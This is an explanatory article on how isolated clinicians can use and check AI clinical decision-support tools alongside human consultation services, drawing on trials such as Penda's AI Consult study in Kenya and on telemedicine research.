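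Clinicians in the AI group also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of their visits with a red result on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues think the tool was teaching clinicians to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Not everyone improved, and those who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

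### Why clinicians pass over good advice

Obong'o and colleagues interviewed 42 clinical officers, managers and other staff about the earlier button. It had no alerts, so the interviews explain why clinicians didn't ask for advice or didn't follow it, rather than why they dismissed pop-ups. Apart from clinicians' confidence in familiar cases, the reasons were mostly practical. The model recommended drugs that aren't sold in Kenya and tests the clinics don't do, and it classed a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Its advice on fluids for dehydration differed slightly from the national protocol. Sometimes the connection failed and no advice came.

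Most of those interviewed still valued the tool, and 99.5% of clinicians' ratings of its answers were positive. But when Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had pressed the button, they found that the clinician changed nothing in response in 62% of them. In 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

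Some alerts in the automatic version were annoying. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Clinicians learn to click through alerts after false alarms like this, but false alarms can't be the main reason they do it. In the randomized trial, Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 92% of them mostly or definitely sound, but clinicians followed only 19.5% in full and 57.3% in part. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4% of cases.

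The interviews also show the tool replacing some consultation with colleagues. Thirteen people said the button had cut the time they spent seeking second opinions, and one was glad to no longer walk from room to room to consult a colleague, "which used to happen a lot".

### What one person can set up

A clinician with no safety department can still borrow some of this. *Closing the Digital Divide* is an American Hospital Association discussion among rural hospital leaders, sponsored by Microsoft. Its main advice on buying AI tools is to distrust the sales pitch, try the tool on a small scale first and revalidate it every year. Hospitals have committees for this, but one person can do a rougher version in a few evenings.

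She should start with a tool that shows its sources and links to the passage it relies on, so she can check claims quickly. If possible, it should also show the model version.

Next she tests it on 20 to 30 of her own past cases in which a hospital letter, test result or later visit settled the diagnosis. Most should be everyday problems, but several should be dangerous, preferably including one she missed. A few should be harmless, to check for false alarms. She copies her original notes, because if she rewrote a case from memory she would naturally include the details that later turned out to matter. She removes anything that identifies the patient, and leaves out her own diagnosis because models tend to repeat it. Before running each case, she writes down what a good answer must contain and what would make it dangerous.

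Her own notes are better test material than textbook cases because they contain her abbreviations, local brand names and local conditions. In Penda's clinics, the model misread "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision. It also treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that level can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters. Faults like these recur, so even a small test has a good chance of exposing them.

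Rare errors are another matter. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues found a potentially harmful recommendation in 7.8% of the model's answers and a major safety concern in 2.5%. Suppose a clinician tests a tool with the same error rates on 30 cases:

- The chance of seeing no harmful answer is 0.922³⁰, or about 9%.
- The chance of seeing no major safety concern is 0.975³⁰, or about 47%.

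A tool that makes a serious error in one answer out of forty would show none in a 30-question test almost half the time. Even 30 harmless answers in a row are compatible with a true rate of harmful advice of nearly 10%, and 20 in a row with about 14%. A pass shows only that the tool isn't terrible. A failure is more informative, because one dangerous answer about chest pain is reason enough to stop asking that tool about chest pain. The test can't rank two good tools, because the difference between 28 and 26 right answers out of 30 could easily be chance.

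When the model changes, the clinician runs the same cases again with the same wording and checks which answers have changed. Models can answer the same question differently on different days, so she should repeat any case that has gone from right to wrong. If six cases have gone from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Two or three such changes are weak evidence that the model has become worse. Companies often update their models and may not tell users of free apps, so she should also repeat the test on a regular schedule, perhaps every three months.

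Between tests, she keeps a log of wrong advice, with the date, the question, the answer, the mistake and how she found out. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, include the frequency of overrides among the things a clinical AI system should monitor. A solo clinician can count her overrides by hand, provided she also notes how often she used the tool, because five mistakes in twenty questions call for a different response than five in a thousand. If three entries concern drugs in pregnancy, she should stop using the tool for those questions. The log holds only the mistakes she noticed, but going through it whenever a hospital letter arrives will let her add some of the ones she missed.

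Finally, she needs a way to work when the tool is down. The more routine a tool becomes, the more an outage disrupts care. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told TIME that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this". A paper folder can hold the dose tables, the list of conditions not to miss, emergency telephone numbers and a blank form for the history and examination, much like the data sheet that the submarine corpsmen found helpful. If she uses only the folder for one morning a month, she will see what is missing from it.

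### A chatbot outside the record

Many clinicians who work alone don't use software like this. Like most of the Heidelberg trainees, they ask a general chatbot on a phone or in another window. It can't see the record and does nothing until they type. Hospitals have the same problem. Aaron Grigg, medical staff president of a rural hospital in Oregon, told the American Hospital Association that staff already used many AI tools without the hospital's knowledge, and that slow approval would lead more of them to do so.

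The objection is right about the automatic trigger, which is central to this approach. A chatbot on a phone has the same weakness as Penda's old button, because the clinician has to choose to use it.

The instructions are easier to copy. A solo clinician can save a note like Penda's and paste it in each time. The note would list the tests and drugs she has, name the national guideline she follows, and ask the AI to start with any missing test or urgent danger. It should be short, because Penda's team found that too many instructions made the answers narrower and less accurate.

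A clinician can remind herself to run a check by tying it to something she already does for every patient. For example, she can clip a list of conditions not to miss to her prescription pad, so that she sees it before she signs. If her record system has simple built-in warnings about doses, allergies and interactions, she should keep them on, because they run automatically whichever chatbot she uses. In 2019, long before it used a language model, Penda had a system of simple reminders for common conditions. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though other quality work was going on at the same time.

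The coaching is the hardest part to replace. Penda got its good results in the weeks when colleagues explained the alerts and someone counted how many each clinician ignored. A clinician working alone would have the software and some training, but no colleague to ask her why she had left an alert red. The February figures are therefore probably the fairer guide for her, even allowing for the faults that Penda later fixed.

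## Keeping a human colleague within reach

The importance of coaching at Penda fits the view that only another person can do a colleague's job. People who hold this view accept that a model may know more medicine than anyone the clinician could telephone, but they point out that it can't watch her work. A colleague on a video link can see her examine the patient and ask her to repeat part of the examination. A colleague who knows her may also point out that she has put one man's chest pain down to anxiety so often that she no longer considers a heart problem.

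Real-Time Virtual Support is British Columbia's 24-hour telephone and video service for rural clinicians. Owens, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Providers’ Experiences Accessing Real-Time Virtual Support*, interviewed 20 doctors, nurses and midwives who use it. One nurse said that when her assessment has a gap, the doctor on the screen asks her to examine the patient further, then watches and coaches her. In *System interventions to support rural access to maternity care*, a nurse praised equipment with a camera that the remote doctor can steer, because it shows more of the patient than "just their face on the fuzzy iPad".

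A colleague can also share the decision and the work. Doctors on the British Columbia service phone around to arrange a transfer while the local doctor stays with the patient. *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors*, an editorial by Price and Von Raesfeld, argues that detecting an illness earlier does not improve outcomes if no clinician is free to respond. The editorial offers no new data, but the point is hard to dispute, because even when an AI tool correctly suspects a heart attack, someone still has to find the patient a bed and a helicopter.

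AI could become a reason to stop making these arrangements. Before the British Columbia service existed, another of its nurses had to call a busy emergency department and might wait one to three hours for an answer. She now asks about many things she would never have called about before. Clinicians evidently ask for more help when it is easy to get, and because a chatbot is easier to reach than a doctor, they may take some of their questions there instead. A health authority that sees fewer calls could reasonably decide that it needs fewer doctors on the line, and a nurse might then be unable to reach one when she needs to.

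### Written questions to a specialist

An eConsult is a written question about a particular patient, which a clinician sends to a specialist through a secure system. The specialist reads it, with any test results, and replies in writing when convenient. (Researchers have also used such questions to test AI models.)

*Family Physician–to–Hospital Specialist Electronic Consultation and Access to Hospital Care* (Peeters, Reichel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 studies, in which the median reply time ranged from one hour to 39 days. The main demand is on the specialist's time, with a median of 5 to 15 minutes per answer. In surveys, family doctors said the reply had made a planned referral unnecessary in 24% to 55% of cases. However, one randomized trial found only a small reduction in referrals, which could have been due to chance, and the reviewers graded the evidence as low or very low in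 quality.

Peeters, Muris and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service*, followed 2,183 eConsults to six departments of a Dutch hospital. The median reply took one working day, and 96.4% arrived within five, though these figures exclude 72 questions that no specialist answered. When sending each question, the GPs had to state whether they would otherwise have referred the patient, and the researchers then checked hospital records for six months. This is better evidence than asking doctors afterwards. About 37% of the eConsults avoided a referral. In another 12%, the patient went to the hospital even though the GP had not planned to refer.

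For a clinician working alone, the 12% may matter more than the 37%. Some of those patients may have needed a specialist without their GP realizing it, though the study can't show whether the visits helped them. Replies often change the plan in smaller ways too. *The Utilization of Electronic Consultations (eConsults) to Address Emerging Questions* covers 268 questions about long COVID from clinicians in Canada. They said that 59% of the replies gave them a new or additional course of action and 35% confirmed the one they had in mind.

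Doctors cannot ask follow-up questions through the Dutch service, and the study excluded emergencies. An eConsult would suit a doctor who wants advice on preventing a patient's long-standing migraines. It would be a poor choice for the 58-year-old woman with a new headache, who could lose her sight to giant cell arteritis before the reply arrived, so her doctor should telephone a colleague instead.

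### Telephone and video links to emergency physicians

The emergency line in British Columbia is called RUDi (Rural Urgent Doctor in-aid). In *Real-Time Virtual Support as an Emergency Department Strategy*, Novak Lauscher, Blacklaws and colleagues (2023) explain that RUDi's doctors answer calls themselves, without an operator, and that most have worked in remote places. The line took 27 calls in its first month, April 2020, and was handling more than 450 a month by January 2022.

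A line like this costs money even when nobody calls. Over that period, RUDi provided 16,104 hours of coverage and 2,838 hours of clinical work, or about one hour of work for every six of coverage. A single village could hardly afford that alone, but 75 communities shared RUDi's service.

*HRSA's evidence-based tele-emergency network grant program* (Heppner, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) covers 4,324 video consultations at 65 mostly rural US hospitals. Only six failed for technical reasons. When a patient needed resuscitation, the consultation typically began a minute before the local clinician first examined the patient in the three networks that took any kind of emergency, and 29 minutes after in the three that handled only certain problems, such as strokes. Someone usually has to suspect a stroke before calling a stroke specialist. All six organizations had at least ten years of telehealth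 experience, so a new service might not run as smoothly. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients did better.

*Effectiveness of Telehealth in Rural and Remote Emergency Departments* (Tsou, Robinson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 comparative studies. Thirteen of the 19 quantitative studies found an improvement in a main outcome, often faster care. However, only two studies were randomized, and none directly linked faster treatment to how patients fared. Having an experienced emergency physician on the line seems likely to help, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect for such an established service.

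RUDi's doctors sometimes go further and take charge of a whole emergency department overnight by video, with a nurse on site and a local doctor on call. *Keeping the door open* (Blacklaws, Pawlovich and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 540 such shifts and recommends the arrangement for departments that average no more than one patient an hour. It suits uncomplicated infections, mild injuries, and patients who clearly need admission or transfer. A stable patient with unexplained abdominal pain can stay until the local doctor examines them the next morning. The paper warns strongly against handing such patients from one video doctor to the next, so that no local doctor assesses them. Blacklaws and colleagues have ties to the program, and they report the number of shifts but not how many patients were harmed or helped, so their claim that the arrangement is safe needs independent support.

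Patients seem to accept the arrangement. *Emergency care via video consultation* reports on interviews with 12 people in northern Sweden who had a nurse beside them and a GP on the screen. They felt included, and they valued speaking to the GP directly.

These links do fail. One doctor told Owens and colleagues about a video call that dropped in the middle of a resuscitation. Another called RUDi while treating a 45-year-old man who was having a heart attack and going into heart failure, and nobody answered. Both still thought well of the service. A clinician who depends on such a service needs a second number on the wall and should know how to reach the same doctors by ordinary telephone.

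### Medical advice at sea

Ships' crews have consulted doctors remotely for about a century. *Early innovations in maritime telemedical services* traces the service from radio to satellite phones and emailed photographs. Doctors ashore now advise all ships, 24 hours a day and for free, according to *Systematic Review on Outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2 on Cruise, Navy and Cargo Ships*. The person asking is usually the captain or an officer with no professional medical training. *The Use of Radio and Telemedicine by TMAS Centers*, a review of the research, found that ships make contact by telephone, email, radio or web platform.

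The description of the patient is often the weak point of a call to shore. *Maritime Telemedicine* notes that officers find it difficult to describe symptoms, and the shore doctor may have little other information. A chatbot that works without a connection could, like the submarine corpsmen's paper data sheet, take the officer through the questions before the call.

### Teaching networks and consultation groups

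Some problems don't need an answer today. For these, a clinician can join a group that meets regularly and talks through cases.

Project ECHO is the best-known teaching network. Sanjeev Arora, a liver specialist at the University of New Mexico, started it in 2003 because patients with hepatitis C were waiting months to see him. Clinicians from scattered practices join a team of specialists by video. One clinician presents a case without identifying the patient, the others ask questions, and the specialists suggest a plan and give a short lesson. The clinician keeps treating the patient and can bring the case back later. In a 2011 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Arora and colleagues reported that treatment cleared the virus in 58.2% of patients at ECHO sites and 57.5% at the university clinic. They did not randomize the patients, and hepatitis C has a well-defined treatment,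 so the result may not apply to vaguer problems.

A therapist in solo practice usually relies on something smaller, perhaps a group of five or six therapists who meet every two weeks, in person or by video, and take turns presenting a client whose identity they have disguised. No member is in charge of the others. They ask the presenter why she chose this approach, what she is avoiding, and whether her feelings about the client are affecting her judgement. A chatbot can ask the same questions. Both it and the group have only her account of the sessions, but the group's members have known her for years, and one of them may notice that she has now described three clients in a row as "resistant".

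The group works badly if members bring only cases that reflect well on them. A fixed rota helps, and so does a rule that each therapist regularly presents a case that is going poorly and one in which she followed AI advice. Members also need a way to reach each other between meetings, because a suicidal client can't wait two weeks. Local colleagues have an advantage in such emergencies. Owens and colleagues heard that the British Columbia doctors struggled with mental health crises and domestic abuse, partly because they didn't know the local services and circumstances.

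### Using AI to prepare the question

Writing a good question to a specialist takes time, and a model can do much of the drafting. The clinician pastes in her notes without the patient's name and asks for half a page that gives the question first, then the findings, test results, current drugs, and what her clinic can and can't do. She then asks what a specialist would want to know that isn't in the notes. She may learn that she needs to take one more measurement from the patient before sending the question, which is especially useful when the service allows only one reply.

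The clinician then checks the draft summary against her notes, since a model can report a normal temperature as a fever. She should leave the AI's diagnosis out of the summary, or put it at the end and label it as the AI's. A neurologist who first reads "probable migraine" starts from the diagnosis that the clinician wanted him to question. At the end of a telephone call, the AI can draft a record of the advice, and she can read it back to the colleague before they hang up.

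The best evidence on preparing a handover comes from a somewhat different setting: large hospitals in China, where many patients arrive without a referral and the specialist knows almost nothing about them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA, which runs on a small OpenAI model. The patient answers its questions on a phone for about three and a half minutes. PreA then writes the specialist a report with the history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

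The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't used it. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with 4 for the control report, so the net saving was roughly 1.1 minutes per patient. Help from staff made no significant difference.

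Specialists also rated how much the report helped them coordinate care, on a scale from 1 to 5. PreA's reports averaged 3.69 and the control reports 1.73. The control reports gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any referral letter would have scored higher. The trial therefore doesn't show whether PreA writes a better referral letter than a family doctor does.

Tao and colleagues found weak evidence that specialists didn't simply adopt the AI's opinion. They trained a classifier to tell from the specialists' notes whether a patient had used PreA, and it did little better than chance. The evidence is weak because they had shown the reports on the patient's phone so that specialists couldn't copy the text, and many notes had blank sections. They also didn't measure health outcomes. The trial suggests that an organized summary can save a specialist some time, which might make a busy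 specialist more willing to take an isolated practitioner's questions. It doesn't show that the practitioner's patients would get better advice, because in the trial the patients supplied the information and no referring clinician took part.

### Decisions not to take on AI advice alone

A clinician can list in advance the decisions she won't make on an AI's advice until another person has agreed. She can still ask the AI about them. She writes the list on a quiet day, because at two in the morning, with a confident answer on the screen, she is likely to find reasons to make an exception.

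A decision belongs on the list if she couldn't undo it, if it depends on something the model can't observe, or if she knows too little about the subject to recognize a wrong answer. Her own list will depend on her training and on the local rules. It might include these:

| Decision | Why another person should agree |
|---|---|
| Sending home a baby under three months old with a fever | A serious infection can look mild at first, and the examination counts for more than anything she can type |
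| Stopping a blood thinner after a bleed | The patient could die of a clot if she stops it, or of bleeding if she doesn't |
| Starting methotrexate or lithium for the first time in her career | A wrong dose can be fatal, and she has no experience to compare the answer with |
| Concluding that a child's injury was an accident | The AI has only the story that the adults told her |
| Letting a suicidal patient go home | The decision depends on the patient's manner and household, and someone should share the plan |

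Five or six entries on the list are enough. With thirty, she would be calling a colleague about half her patients and would soon stop. The list also can't cover the many cases where a serious illness is only possible and the decision to call depends on how probable it is.

Written rules seem to prompt people to call. *The role of telehealth in sepsis care in rural emergency departments* draws on interviews with 27 rural emergency staff and the physicians who advise them about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Reasons for calling included policies on what a clinician may do alone, inexperience, and very sick patients. Barriers included reluctance to call. A rule helps with reluctance because the clinician can say that she always calls about this, without having to admit that she is unsure.

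### A colleague who reads past cases

In a delayed review, a colleague elsewhere reads a sample of the clinician's past cases, along with the AI's answers, and looks for serious errors. The review comes too late for most of these patients, although the clinician can call back anyone who is still at risk. It can reveal a habit, such as accepting the AI's antibiotic choices without checking for allergies. Someone other than the clinician should draw the sample at random, because she would naturally remember the cases that went well.

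A clean review can mislead in the same way as a clean test of an AI tool. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*

If a colleague reads five of a clinician's cases a month and finds no serious errors all year, the upper bound on the clinician's serious error rate is 3/60, or 5%. The clinician could still be making a serious error with one patient in twenty. To lower the bound to 1%, the colleague would have to read 300 cases without finding a serious error. At five minutes per case, reading 60 cases takes five hours and reading 300 takes twenty-five.

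The formula also assumes that the reviewer spots every serious error. If he spots only half, the serious error rate could still be as high as 10% after 60 cases in which he finds none. He could realistically miss errors, because he has only her notes, and the physicians who rated Penda's visits often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

The reviewer can learn more from the same number of cases by including more in which the clinician and the AI disagreed. In most of these, at least one of them was wrong, so serious errors are probably more common. The reviewer can also see whether the clinician tends to overrule good advice or accept bad advice. The note she wrote before opening the chatbot can be used to find these cases.

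Suppose a clinician used AI for 1,000 patients last year and disagreed with it about 100. A random sample of 60 would contain only about six disagreements, so the reviewer reads 30 disagreements and 30 agreements instead. He finds three serious errors among the disagreements and none among the agreements. Combining the two groups would overstate the error rate at 5% (3 out of 60), because disagreements make up half of the sample but only a tenth of her cases. Weighting each group by its share of her cases gives an estimate of 10% of 100 cases plus 0% of 900, or ten errors in 1,000 patients (1%).

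Even that figure is incomplete, so the reviewer should report the two groups separately. If he finds no serious errors in 30 cases where the clinician and the AI agreed, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 10%, or 90 serious errors among its 900 patients. He can't skip these cases, because the clinician and the AI can make the same mistake. If he has time to review more cases next year, he should probably choose more from this group.

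### When there is nobody to call

These services can be missing, slow or unpaid where clinicians are most isolated. British Columbia, the Netherlands and the American Midwest have money and specialists, but a clinical officer in a one-room Kenyan clinic may have neither a video service nor anyone with time to answer an eConsult. Similar gaps exist within rich countries. *Provider‐to‐provider telemedicine for sepsis is used less frequently*, a study of 23 rural American hospitals, found less use of video consultation for sepsis in communities with high social vulnerability. A nurse in British Columbia told Owens and colleagues that the internet in the more remote nursing stations was too poor for the video carts to work.

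Payment is a problem even where a service saves money overall. *Cost-Effectiveness of Tele-Video-Consultation for the Neuro-Surgical Emergency Management at the General Hospitals* estimates that remote advice from Italian neurosurgeons saved an average of €1,842 per patient at 2009 prices, and that 73% of 1,676 patients didn't need a transfer. Neither the neurosurgeon who answers the call nor the clinician who makes it receives those savings. If nobody pays for their time, the service depends on goodwill and may disappear when one helpful specialist retires.

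For emergencies, the objection is largely right. A clinician can't set up a 24-hour line herself, and it would be unreasonable to tell her to ignore an AI system at 3 a.m. because she ought to have a colleague. Where no one is available, a health ministry or an employer should provide the human safeguard. AI may be the only advice she can get in the meantime, but that doesn't justify closing a line that already exists.

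Slower kinds of contact are much easier to arrange. Delayed review needs no video or specialist on duty, and clinicians can send the files when the connection works. Two clinicians in neighboring districts could read five of each other's cases a month, spending about 25 minutes each. They could also exchange phone numbers and agree on the hours when each will answer. Two generalists will share some knowledge gaps, so a specialist should look at a few of the cases when one is willing.

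## Relying on the AI where it does better than the clinician

When a clinical officer is treating a sick child at 3 a.m. and has nobody to telephone, an AI system is her only source of advice. People who think clinicians should rely on AI where it performs better therefore ask whether the child does better with the AI's advice than he would if the officer decided alone. They don't compare the AI with a specialist, because none is available.

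Safe practice also includes counting the harm from rejecting good advice. A patient suffers just as much when a doctor dismisses a correct warning as when she follows a wrong suggestion, but the dismissed warning looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, while someone may well blame the AI for the wrong suggestion. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an AI tool that flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious when the endocrinologist thinks it is a harmless cyst. Accepting the warning may lead to unnecessary treatment. Overruling it means extra paperwork and a worried patient, and the patient could come to harm if the tool was right.

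According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* goes further and claims that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also outperforms doctors who work with AI, so a doctor who supervises it could make care worse. This is at least possible. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who reviews them all has 10 mistakes to correct and 90 right answers she could wrongly overrule, and she improves the results only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

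### Deferring, scrutinizing and collaborating

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose a more moderate version, in which the clinician defers to the AI on tasks where it performs better, scrutinizes its advice where she performs better, and collaborates with it where neither is clearly ahead. They were replying to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in which researchers planted errors in the AI's advice. Under their framework, following an AI is not a failing in itself, because a clinician who follows a better performer will copy some of its errors but still make fewer than she would alone.

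A doctor can use all three approaches with one patient. An AI model is probably better than a village doctor at listing the possible causes of the 58-year-old woman's new headache, while the doctor is better at judging whether the artery at her temple is tender. The doctor would work through with the AI whether to start steroids tonight, before any specialist has seen her, because that decision depends on both the possible causes and the exam.

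Rodman and Zwaan apply a similar standard to research in a separate paper. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* reports that they would ask whether the clinician and the AI together reason better than the clinician alone. That is a sensible test for a clinician with no colleague to consult, though it is less demanding than peer consultation.

To use the framework, a clinician has to know where the AI does better, which clinicians rarely know. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* gives an example from radiology in which researchers did know. They sorted scans by how reliable the AI's assessment was and compared its performance with radiologists'. The radiologists were least accurate on the scans that the AI was most confident were low-risk, because they flagged many harmless ones as suspicious. A hospital with results like these could tell its radiologists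 where to give the AI's opinion more weight. A village clinician using a general chatbot has no such results for the chest pain, rashes and feverish children they see. Some studies do suggest which kinds of task AI does better than clinicians.

### Written cases favor the AI

A trial from Lahore found one of the largest benefits of AI help. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan, and 58 finished. All of them first took a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to recognize its mistakes, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-4o.

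Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. According to the trial's registration, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*, those without GPT-4o could use any resource except a language model, including PubMed and ordinary Google results. Experts scored the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the next steps. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

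GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi told LUMS involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Always copying the AI's answers would therefore have raised the physicians' average score but made their answers worse in some cases where a warning sign mattered.

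An earlier American trial found almost no benefit. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases, and the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that describes the trial, notes that nobody tested why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. In a trial of 92 physicians making treatment decisions, those using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

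Training may explain why the Lahore physicians gained more, but everyone in the trial received it, so the trial can't show how much it contributed. The Lahore physicians also had more room to improve, since their colleagues without AI scored 43%, compared with 74% in the American trial, although the scores are not strictly comparable. If AI helps most where unaided performance is weakest, a lone clinician working outside her expertise could gain more than a hospital specialist would.

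Two African studies compare AI with the kind of colleague a health worker might phone. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), 51 Kenyan doctors answered nurses' written questions. Just over half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, which is typical of those who advise nurses in public clinics there. Six family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a doctor or one of five AI models had written them.

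The models scored higher than the doctors in 9 of 11 areas. The gap was especially large for omissions of critical information, where the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models averaged between 4.16 and 4.68 (a higher score means fewer omissions). Omissions are the errors that a clinician checking alone finds hardest to catch, so this is one of the better reasons to take AI advice seriously. However, the doctors wrote short answers by hand in a workshop and may have left out things they would mention in conversation.

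In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 community health workers in Rwanda, who have much narrower training than nurses, recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about patients typical of their work. Local general practitioners and senior nurses answered as if they were running a telephone advice service, and five AI models answered the same questions.

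Experts compared the answers to 506 of these questions. All five models outscored the local clinicians when the questions were in English. The best model, Gemini-2, beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. In Kinyarwanda, one medical model, Meditron, gave unusable answers, and the other four scored about 0.15 points lower than in English but still outscored the clinicians. An AI answer in English cost about a third of a cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's, although Rutunda and colleagues think the fees they paid overstate the usual cost.

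The study probably makes the models look better than they are, for two reasons. First, the raters seemed to prefer long, structured answers, but two correct sentences may be more useful to a health worker treating a convulsing child. Second, nurses had rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recorded questions, some because they left out information an adviser would need. Health workers would still ask those questions on a real telephone line, and a doctor would ask for the child's age or weight. The study allowed only one question and one answer, which ruled out follow-up questions.

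Newer models have also done well against experienced doctors. Narang reports that OpenAI's o1-preview outperformed physicians on several common reasoning tasks in a *Science* study, but warns that the results don't show that AI can practice medicine independently. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* adds that real decisions also depend on examining the patient and interpreting images. This limitation matters most to a clinician working alone, who must pick out the relevant findings that the writer of a test case would already have chosen.

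### A trial with real patients

The best test so far used the automatic version of AI Consult in Penda's clinics. From 22 April to 16 July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with it (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients and analyzed 9,347, after excluding 90 they couldn't follow up and 254 who had seen more than one clinical officer.

Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each clinician was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two family physicians from an independent Kenyan panel reviewed each reported event, also without knowing the group.

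Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favors the AI, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused.

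Financial interests are less of a concern in this trial than in the study by Korom and colleagues, which OpenAI paid for. The Gates Foundation funded this trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but took no part in the trial's design or analysis. However, two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Why the two results point in opposite directions

The raw percentages slightly favor working without AI, and the adjusted odds ratio favors working with it. This can happen when one group sees more of its patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

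| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk clinic | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Lower-risk clinic | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of the patients it is used for attend the higher-risk clinic.

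Penda's patients were also unevenly split between the two groups, because the researchers randomized clinicians, who work at particular clinics and see different numbers of patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure for reasons unrelated to the AI, the raw figures would make the AI look worse than it was. Adjusting for clinicians also matters, because a few busy clinicians with many failures can distort a raw total.

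Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, so this is only the most likely reason. The adjusted figure is the better guide because it compares patients at the same clinic, but it relies on a statistical model fitted to 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician. The model also pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 of 16 clinics where the estimates favored AI Consult are not independent confirmations. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. That is a small loss, but it could affect the comparison because the raw totals differ by only eight failures.

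The trial was too small to be conclusive. The researchers had designed it to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, but one of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. This is partly because most primary care patients recover anyway. His colleague Alastair Denniston says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even a meaningful improvement in clinicians' reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly.

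### Better notes and better plans

The evidence of improvement was clearer for the notes. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing whether the clinician had AI help. Clinicians with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), a comprehensive note (1.68) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). An odds ratio of 1.74 would raise a 50% chance of a good rating to about 64%.

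As in the study by Korom and colleagues, some of this gain may come from fuller notes. When Agweyu and colleagues looked at specific decisions, they found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescriptions, the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, or the detection of malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were small, so the study could have missed real improvements. But if diagnoses and treatment plans had improved as much as the ratings suggest, at least one of these measures should probably have improved too.

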